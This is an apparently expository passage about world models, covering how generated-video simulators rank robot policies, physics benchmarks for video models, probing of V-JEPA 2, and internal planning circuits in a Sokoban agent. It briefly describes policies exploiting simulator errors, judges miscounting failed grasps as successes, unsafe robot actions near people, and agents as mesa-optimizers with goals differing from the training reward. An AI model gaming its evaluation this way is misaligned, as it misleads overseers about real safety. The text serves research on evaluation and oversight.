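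Neither announcement gives a success rate, so the demonstrations show that an agent can act in these worlds, but not how reliably or whether practice there helps it elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* web page describes the latest version, SIMA 2, as an agent that "plays, reasons, and learns with you." In one of Genie 2's published mistakes, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing. An agent that ran away would have been reacting sensibly to an event with no cause, which suggests that results from these worlds need careful interpretation.

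Self-driving companies have a stronger reason to want such worlds, since they can't stage real crashes. The encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)* reports that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 as the basis for a specialised world model. Simulated driving is useful for judging safety only if its results match those on real roads, and that kind of comparison is cheaper to make with robot arms.

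### Running a robot's policy inside Veo

The most thorough comparison so far is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind's robotics team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in generated video and checked the results against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

Their simulator is a version of Veo 2, a model that normally makes videos from written descriptions. They trained it further on robot recordings so that, given a picture of the scene and a sequence of future arm positions, it generates the video that should follow. The robot has an overhead camera, a side camera and one on each wrist. The model generates the four views together as tiles of a single picture to keep them consistent.

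A test begins with one real picture from each camera and an instruction, such as to put a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The policy outputs one second of arm movements. Veo generates what the cameras would record during those movements, the policy responds to the new pictures, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it a success or failure.

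The simulator doesn't require any information about how the policy works, and the policy doesn't need a human-readable plan. The overseer watches the same frames that the policy receives, so a small object missing from the video is also missing from the policy's input. With Dreamer, the policy acts on the latent state, so the decoded frames may leave out something it uses.

### How well the scores matched

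For ordinary scenes, Choromanski and colleagues made 80 combinations of five tasks with different object positions, backgrounds and instructions, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in Spanish. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated with them, and the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately.

The researchers used two measures of agreement. Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order. For each policy i, it takes the largest real gap between i and any policy j that the simulator wrongly ordered relative to i, and then averages these gaps over all n policies:

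MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator has i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0],

where R is the real success rate. An invented example with three policies shows how the two measures behave.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest wrongly ordered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.05 |
| C | 55% | 35% | 0.05 |

The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the rank violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.03. The correlation is 0.91. Both are good scores, even though every simulated success rate is 20 to 30 points too low. A developer could use this simulator to pick a policy, but not to decide whether the policy succeeds often enough to release.

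Simulated and real success rates can also match when individual runs from the same starting scene don't. A policy could succeed in half of its simulated runs and half of its real ones, but from different starting scenes. The published comparison is between rates, so it supports forecasts of how often a policy will succeed but is much weaker evidence of what a robot will do in its next eight seconds.

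### Changing the scene

To test unfamiliar situations, the researchers described a change to the starting picture in words, and an image generator applied it to the overhead view. Another version of Veo 2 then generated the matching views from the other three cameras. The changes were a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. The researchers then recreated the scenes as closely as they could on real tables and tested five versions of the policy.

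For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and a new object most. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. That correlation is fairly weak evidence on its own, because it covers only four kinds of change. But the simulator also predicted how different policies would compare under the same change, especially for cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with new objects, so there was less difference to predict.

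The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana. In many of the failures with new objects, it similarly went for a more familiar object. A success rate alone would not have shown whether the robot chose the wrong object or grasped the right one clumsily, and the two problems require different training data.

### Adding hazards

The same editing method can add a knife, a hot pan or a person's hand to the scene without endangering anyone. Choromanski and colleagues generated pictures paired with requests, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select the useful pairs. Each pair had to contain a hazard that could be recognised only from the picture and the request together. It also had to leave something unclear, such as which bottle to pick up or where it would be safe to put it down. The researchers left out requests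 that were dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without any simulation.

In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers set up these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

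These results go further than a ranking, because the simulator predicted a particular kind of accident before it had happened on a real robot. However, Choromanski and colleagues give examples rather than rates. An overseer would also want to know how many of the simulated accidents didn't happen in reality, and how many real accidents the simulator failed to predict. The second number is harder to get because it requires testing real robots in scenes where the simulator predicts no accident.

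### Other simulators of this kind

*WorldGym* describes a similar system that also starts from real pictures and runs policies in an action-conditioned video model. A vision-language model, rather than a person, scores the videos, which makes it practical to run far more tests. The simulated success rates again correlated highly with the real ones. This supports the Veo study's finding with a different video model, but the evidence isn't fully independent because Sherry Yang co-wrote both papers.

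Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They write in *DeltaWorld* that WorldGym and two similar systems, WorldEval and dWorldEval, preserve the ranking of policies "to some extent". They add that when a robot nudges a small object, nearly all of the picture stays the same, so a model can score well in training while missing the one change that matters. During a rollout, these errors add up until objects drift or pass through each other.

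DeltaWorld addresses this by predicting only the change in the latent state and adding it to the current state. In training, it also gives more weight to the places where the robot touches something. It finds these places by removing the arm and the object from a picture and checking which parts of the latent state change. On recordings from several kinds of robot, DeltaWorld's error was 47% lower than an earlier simulator's on one standard measure of video error and 31% lower on another. Better video should make for better tests, but these measures don't show whether the simulator ranks policies more accurately.

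### How a simulated test can mislead

A simulator's errors matter most when they reverse the order of the options, as with the robot's shortcut and detour. Suppose two policies succeed 70% and 60% of the time in the real world, and the better one relies on pinching small objects, which the simulator handles badly. In simulation, the better policy might succeed only 40% of the time and the other 50%, so the developer would choose the worse policy. Choromanski and colleagues found that contact with small objects was a weakness. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

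Some video model errors make a policy look better than it is. In successful demonstrations, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. A model trained mostly on such demonstrations may show a cup rising even when the gripper has missed it, and an automatic judge may then count the video as a success. Comparing an open and a closed gripper, as Terver and colleagues did, is a simple way to check for this error.

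The low simulated success rates in the Veo study suggest that such errors in the robot's favor were not the main problem. But a simulator that underestimates success can still underestimate harm. If the simulated gripper drops a knife too easily, the robot will fail its task, and the overseer won't see what it would have done near a person while holding the knife.

The policies in the Veo study had learned from recordings of people controlling real robots, so they could not have adapted to Veo's mistakes. WorldGym's subtitle, *Evaluating and Improving Policies in a World Model*, proposes also training policies in the simulator. A policy trained this way could exploit the simulator's errors, as the Doom controller did, so the developer would need a separately trained simulator or some real trials for the final comparison.

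Unfamiliar scenes are another problem, because overseers most need tests there and the video model has the least relevant data. The real trials covered cloths, soft toys and a few new objects on a table. They give some reason to trust the simulator with another toy, but less with spilled water or a child reaching across the table. In edited scenes, three of the four camera views are guesses based on the overhead picture. If an object's height isn't clear from above, the wrist cameras may show it at the wrong height, and the policy may avoid a collision in simulation that it would cause in reality.

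The tester and the tested system can also share blind spots. The objects and tasks in the ordinary scenes were similar to the training data of both the policies and the video model, so good agreement there is unsurprising. In the hazard tests, Gemini models edited the pictures and selected the scenes, and the tested policies came from the Gemini Robotics family. If these models all fail to recognise some danger, the selection step may leave it out and the policy may also fail to avoid it, so the test would find nothing wrong. A set of hazards taken from injury reports or suggested by people who work with robots would be less likely to have the same gaps.

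Detecting accidents that are rare even in the right scene takes many runs. If a policy causes no accident in 300 independent simulated runs, its simulated accident rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the simulator reproduces only half of the accidents that would really happen, the limit for the real robot is 2%. More simulated runs can lower both figures, but only real trials can show what share of accidents the simulator misses. Each Veo run also lasted only eight seconds, too short to include an accident that takes a minute to develop, such as a cup being left near the edge of a table and later knocked off.

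## Whether video models learn the laws of physics

A simulated test is most valuable in scenes that nobody has filmed, where a video model can't simply repeat its training data. Suppose a model generates a video of a thrown ball. The video may look real even though the ball lands in the wrong place. The ball may land in the right place only because the training videos included many similar throws. The network may contain a quantity that represents the ball's velocity, so that changing it changes the predicted path. Or the model may have learned a rule that also holds for throws faster than any it was trained on. Realistic video, correct predictions, a usable internal variable and a general law each need a different kind of test.

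### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the simplest scene, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In the others, two balls collide or a ball moving sideways falls under gravity. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and calculated their speeds.

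The training videos covered speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. Some tests used new speeds and sizes within the training ranges, and others used values outside them, such as speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5. For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the range. The measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos, so the model could hardly have done better. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. An error that large throughout the clip would put the ball about 1.2 units out of place in a scene 10 units wide.

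More data did not solve the problem. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, a smaller model's error outside the training range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. Starting from Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on large amounts of other video, gave a larger error of 0.908. Kang and colleagues conclude that these models cannot discover physical laws through scaling alone. But their largest model had 456 million parameters, and even the first Genie was more than 20 times that size.

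The model's accuracy depends on whether the training data surround the test case. When the researchers left a wide gap in the middle of the training speeds, balls in the model's videos that started at a middle speed sped up or slowed down to match the training videos. When the gap was narrow, the model mostly got the missing speeds right. In collisions, it also handled missing pairs of speeds well if the training data included pairs on all sides of them.

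### New combinations of familiar objects

Most new situations combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. To test whether video models can handle such combinations, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and hit each other. Each video contained a red ball and objects of four of eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten for testing and asked ten people whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

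When the model was trained on only six combinations of object types, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations to be physically wrong, although the training videos had included every pair of types. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. For combinations seen in training, it was always 2% or 3%. A smaller model trained on all 60 got 24% of the new ones wrong.

The researchers recommend collecting more varied combinations rather than just more video. That seems sensible, but each added combination also brought 100,000 more videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

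The models could also combine events they had only seen separately. In one training set, some videos showed two balls colliding and others showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. When two balls then collided near a wall, the model correctly showed the blue one bouncing off it. This ability is useful for a simulator, and it doesn't require the model to have learned a law that holds at every speed.

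### Matching the nearest training case

To test how models handle unfamiliar cases, Kang and colleagues trained one model on fast balls moving right and another on fast balls moving in both directions, then tested both on slow balls. The first model made the balls speed up. The second sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the opening frames, as if it had matched the ball to a leftward training video. Both results violate the law of inertia, but they make sense if the models imitate similar training cases.

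Which case is closest depends on which features count most. In one experiment, every training video showed either a red ball or a blue square. When the test began with a blue ball, the model kept the colour and turned the ball into a square. A red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. By comparing the other features in pairs, the researchers found the order

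colour > size > speed > shape.

When a model couldn't match every feature, it tended to keep those ranked higher and change those ranked lower. Replacing the part of the generator that compresses video didn't change the order, although the preference for size over speed was then slight.

These are poor priorities for a robot, because a cup's shape determines whether it rolls and how a gripper can hold it, while its colour doesn't affect how it slides. A model that treats a red mug like the red ball in its training videos could make a serious mistake even if the video it generates looks realistic.

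Some errors occur because the images lack necessary information. If a ball is one pixel wider than a gap, for example, the picture may not show whether the ball fits through. The model can then generate a believable but wrong outcome, and learning mechanics better wouldn't prevent the error.

### Surprise at impossible events

With natural video, researchers can't list everything a model has seen, so they need other tests. One is the violation-of-expectation method, which comes from research on infants. Psychologists show babies two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. If the babies look longer at the impossible scene, the psychologists infer that the babies expected the toy to still be there.

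Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicts the representation of the next few frames, and the program compares this with the representation of the frames that actually follow:

surprise = distance(predicted representation, actual representation).

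Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In one video it comes out on the other side, and the surprise at four successive moments is 2, 2, 2 and 3. In the other it never comes out, and the values are 2, 2, 2 and 8. The program picks the second video as the impossible one because its average surprise is higher, at 3.5 compared with 2.25. Random guessing would be right half the time. The two videos have to match in every other way, because a flickering light could also raise the surprise.

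V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which cover more physical principles. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than an untrained network. The language models were asked which video was impossible, so the comparison with them is less direct. Each model's score on each principle comes from whichever length of preceding video worked best, so the scores are closer to a ceiling than to typical performance.

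The results varied by principle. On GRASP, smaller V-JEPA models clearly beat untrained networks at detecting when an object disappeared or hung in the air without support, but showed no significant gain for solidity, collisions or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model processes too few frames per second to follow precise contacts, which a robot has to predict whenever it picks something up.

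This kind of test also requires little accuracy. A model can rate a ball's disappearance as unexpected without predicting where the ball should have come out. A high score is evidence that the model's predictions reflect some regularity, such as the persistence of objects, but a planner may need the ball's position to within a centimetre.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more complex and varied scenes than the first IntPhys. Its videos test whether objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. Most of the models tested scored around 50%, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA's 98% on the first IntPhys is therefore weak evidence of how well such models handle more complex scenes. The IntPhys 2 results date from June 2025, so they are also a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

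### Comparing generated video with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ tests whether a video generator can continue a video of a real experiment. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, 2025) filmed 66 small experiments involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, each twice and from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame of that clip, then generates the next five seconds.

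Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move in the real and generated videos. The simplest divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If movement covers 100 patches of the real video and 80 of the generated one, with 60 in common, the result is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 50%. The fourth measure compares the colours of individual pixels.

A real experiment never repeats exactly, so the benchmark films each one twice and scores models relative to how closely the two films match. On the simplest measure, the two real films overlapped by 68% on average, so a model with an overlap of 50% would score 50/68, or about 74%.

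In January 2025, the best of eight models tested by Motamed and colleagues scored 29.5 out of 100 for physics. OpenAI's first Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the generated video from a pair, was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but with only eight models they could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also tended to cut to another camera angle, which lowered its score but has little to do with physics.

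A later audit found more problems of this kind. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, judged that 69 of the 198 descriptions used for testing were wrong or unclear, and that 59 of the real videos contained distracting movement, such as that of a rotating apparatus. They corrected both and also changed the scoring, so that each video now has a score of its own:

score = ¼[min(1, r₄/v₄) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃)].

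Here v₁ to v₃ are the generated video's results on the three measures of movement, v₄ is its pixel error, and r₁ to r₄ are the same four values for the second real film. The table shows the average scores for models tested in 2026, using the corrected videos and the new formula.

| Model | Original descriptions | Revised descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
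| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

All six models still score far below 100, but small differences between their scores mean little. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order between the original method and the revised one. Sora 2 gained almost 11 points from the new descriptions, largely because it moved the camera less. With the original descriptions, it had scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026, so a developer who relied on the October result would have badly misjudged the version available six months later.

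Text descriptions can also reveal the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the scene's dynamics or because the fall was in the text. Physics-IQ's descriptions are therefore supposed to cover the set-up and what starts the event, but not the outcome.

Physics-IQ requires much more accurate prediction than a test of surprise does. It can also be too strict, because a physically possible outcome loses points if it differs from the filmed one. It doesn't check whether a generated video conserves energy or momentum. A good score wouldn't prove that a model had learned a physical law, because people outside the company that trained it may not know whether its training data included similar experiments.

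### Looking for speed and direction inside the network

A model could represent physical quantities internally without using them well in its predictions. Researchers look for these quantities with probes, simple readouts trained to recover a quantity from a network's activity. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*.

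Probes of V-JEPA 2's early layers could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell again towards the last layers. Probes could detect a ball's speed from the first layers, but could detect its direction of motion only from about the depth where accuracy on IntPhys rose. A planner built on the final layer might therefore lose some of the physical information.

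The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, even though Garrido and colleagues had found that VideoMAEv2's surprise was little better than chance. Both results can be true because a probe learns from labelled examples and can pick up information that the model's own predictions don't use.

A conventional physics simulator would use the same stored velocity to predict a ball's path and to detect an impossible turn. Joseph and colleagues found little sign of such sharing. The activity that encoded direction overlapped by only 7–13% with the activity that separated possible from impossible videos. Both still depended on the same processing. When the researchers suppressed connections between nearby patches and frames in the layers where direction appears, the direction probe's fit fell from 0.97 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while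 the ability to classify still images hardly changed.

They also tried to change the direction that the network represented. In an Interaction Network, a person can overwrite a ball's velocity directly, but V-JEPA 2 spread direction over 40 to 50 components. Changing one of them left the readout more than 80 degrees from the intended direction, while changing all of them together brought it to within half a degree.

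However, the researchers judged success by the probe's readout. They did not show that the model would then predict a ball moving in the new direction, which an overseer would need in order to ask "what if the ball went left?" *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also intervenes on the internal activity of a video encoder, VideoMAE.

These experiments used simple moving balls, so they may also not show how a network represents natural scenes. The result may depend on the training data too. Joseph and colleagues cite a network, trained on simulations of physical equations, where changing just a few components was enough to control a physical effect.

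### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can even predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, given as coordinates instead of video. It predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems very accurately.

Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as

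F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. The formulas it found made no physical sense, and they changed with the sample of solar systems.

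Planets move in regular ellipses, so a model can predict an orbit by continuing its shape, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Continuing the shape doesn't work for questions such as how a spacecraft will move when it fires its engine. The test doesn't rule out that the network contained some information about force. But if the model had based its predictions on Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough to reveal that.

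### What a planner needs

Planning requires predictions accurate enough to rank the available actions correctly. It doesn't require good pictures, as V-JEPA 2-AC's robot trials demonstrated. It also doesn't require a velocity that a person can read or edit, though an overseer would find one useful.

Most of the tests above don't measure this directly, because they test whether a model can predict how a scene will continue by itself, not how a robot's actions would change it. Alrasheed and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings of a type of robot that was not in its training data. The model favoured the robot's recorded actions over random ones when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance when it was ten steps ahead. This may have been partly because its rollouts were too short to reach the target.

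A planner does not need a general law as long as it considers only actions that the training data cover well. Suppose a robot has learned from pushes that send a cup sliding at up to 1 metre per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a cup moving at 1 metre per second stops after about 10 centimetres. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 metres per second the cup would slide about 41 centimetres. A model that copies the nearest training case might predict 10 centimetres. If the edge of the table is 30 centimetres away, the planner could choose the faster push and knock the cup to the floor.

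To prevent this, a developer could record faster pushes or limit the planner to 1 metre per second. The limit takes less work and is easier for an overseer to check, but it doesn't control the cup's weight, its shape or the surface of the table, which can also fall outside the range of the recordings.

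## Agents built without a world model that learn one anyway

Unlike a video model, a model-free agent isn't trained to predict what happens next. Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) whether such an agent could learn to plan anyway. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent became the most closely studied implicit planner.

### A memory laid out like the board

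A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose latent state keeps the layout of the image. For each square of a Sokoban board, it stores a list of numbers, which it updates using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. DRC stacks several of these networks in layers and runs the whole stack several times, called ticks, before each move. The usual version has three layers and three ticks. It also sends a summary of the whole board to every square so that information can travel quickly.

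Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and improve when given more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new Sokoban levels, compared with 96% for a large image network without memory and 84% for I2A, which they retrained under the same conditions. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. When trained on 10,000 levels, DRC did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse.

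To test whether extra thinking time helps, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents gained no new information, but they solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a similar agent showed this benefit within its first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time there.

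### Reading the plan from the squares

Elaborate rules of thumb could also produce good play and a benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, using two concepts: the side from which it will next enter a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never.

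The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's activity to look for these concepts. The smallest probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and gives each of the five values a score. It therefore has 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable numbers, far too few for it to solve Sokoban by itself. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the board the agent receives as input.

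Most squares play no further part in a level, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to all five answers and has a maximum of 1. A probe scores well only if it finds most cases of each answer and raises few false alarms. The table gives the range of scores over the agent's three layers.

| Concept | Agent's activity, one square | Board, one square | Agent's activity, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
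|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side from which the agent enters | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Direction of the box push | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the probes' input doubled the scores of the probes that read the board, but helped the other probes much less. The agent therefore seems to store most of its plan for each square at that square.

The agent's plan shows where each box will go, but not always which box will go first. The agent does not seem to store a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes, with 10,240 adjustable numbers, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer, and these did only somewhat better than probes that read the board. An overseer could therefore use the plan to foresee the solution but still be unable to predict a particular move, such as the fifth.

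### How the plan forms and changes

Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after every tick, so they could follow a plan as it formed. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, an efficient method in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle.

The agent also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then along it to a target. The route was short, but the box would have blocked the agent from getting behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the agent changed which box would go to which target. It still formed plans when the researchers removed the player from the board or made a wall appear across the obvious route.

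The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan. In a broader test, they made the agent wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. As the ticks went by, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did. The plans still often contained mistakes, more about the agent's path than about the boxes, but the agent usually corrected them later.

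### Making the agent take the long way

To check that the agent acted on the plans they had decoded, Bush and colleagues changed them and watched what happened. Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each of its five answers. Adding one of these lists to the numbers g at a square,

g′ = g + w,

pushes the agent towards representing that answer there.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. In half the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random lists of similar size for comparison.

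| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random | Box's path | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These interventions changed the agent's behaviour, whereas the V-JEPA 2 experiment changed only a probe's readout. However, the researchers blocked the short route by repeating the "never" marks at every step, rather than intervening only once.

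Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with clearer plans solved more levels when given extra time to compute.

The agent's plan was unusually easy to find because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in an image network without this recurrent memory and in a DRC agent that plays MiniPacman. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent in an ordinary environment would also learn to plan.

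### The circuit that draws the arrows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC agent builds its plan. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan without a probe.

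To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

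Suppose a Sokoban box stands at the left end of a corridor and a target lies several squares to the right. The network first marks "push right" at the box and next to the target. One set of weights then copies the mark one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left, until the two lines of marks meet. These weights encode the rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned transition model, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next board.

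The same weights can remove a bad path. The network puts negative values at obstacles, and the weights carry these back along the line of marks until the path disappears and another can take its place. If two routes remain for one box, the stronger set of marks suppresses the weaker. Removing the weights responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

Understanding the mechanism let the researchers adapt the agent to a larger board. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level once they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

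The circuit also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter route. The training reward deducts a little for every step, but the marks on a long path are no weaker than those on a short one. The agent chooses the short path because its two ends join first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. An overseer who had only watched the agent play might have concluded that it compares route lengths, and so failed to predict this choice.

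Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They interpret the path channels as a learned estimate of value that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The circuit evidence doesn't fully support this interpretation, and 21 of the channels still have no clear meaning. Finding the agent's plan also took a great deal of work, whereas MuZero's search tree lists its moves explicitly. Chung and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for prediction.

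### Why a capable agent must contain a model

The DRC results concern one kind of network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if any agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, however the agent was built.

In their setting, the agent receives a goal made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, any of which will do. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

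agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ = 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses either-or goals to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot slips 30% of the time when it steps onto a wet tile, and an overseer wants to recover that number. The overseer asks the robot to either press a red button and then slip at most k times in ten attempts, or press a green button and then slip more than k times. The robot can't affect its chance of slipping, so it should press the button for whichever outcome is more likely.

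| k | Chance of at most k slips | Chance of more than k slips | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent switches to red at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely outcome if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Only the first action matters, so the overseer doesn't need access to the robot's network or to see it attempt the task.

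More attempts give a finer measurement but require deeper goals. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt involves reaching the tile and getting a particular result, and the button adds one more sub-goal. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. For P = 0.01 with the same n and δ, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than P.

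Even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about such a rare event. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts, and an event with a probability of 1% has a 61% chance of never happening in 50 attempts. The agent would bet on "at most zero", just as it would if the event were impossible, so the estimate would be zero in both cases. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would require the agent to handle goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need to learn rare transitions. This is a serious gap for an overseer, since many accidents are rare.

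An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model. To reach a square on the next move, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether two actions had a 60% and 50% chance of working or a 90% and 10% chance, so its choices can't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds even for a perfect agent.

They also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

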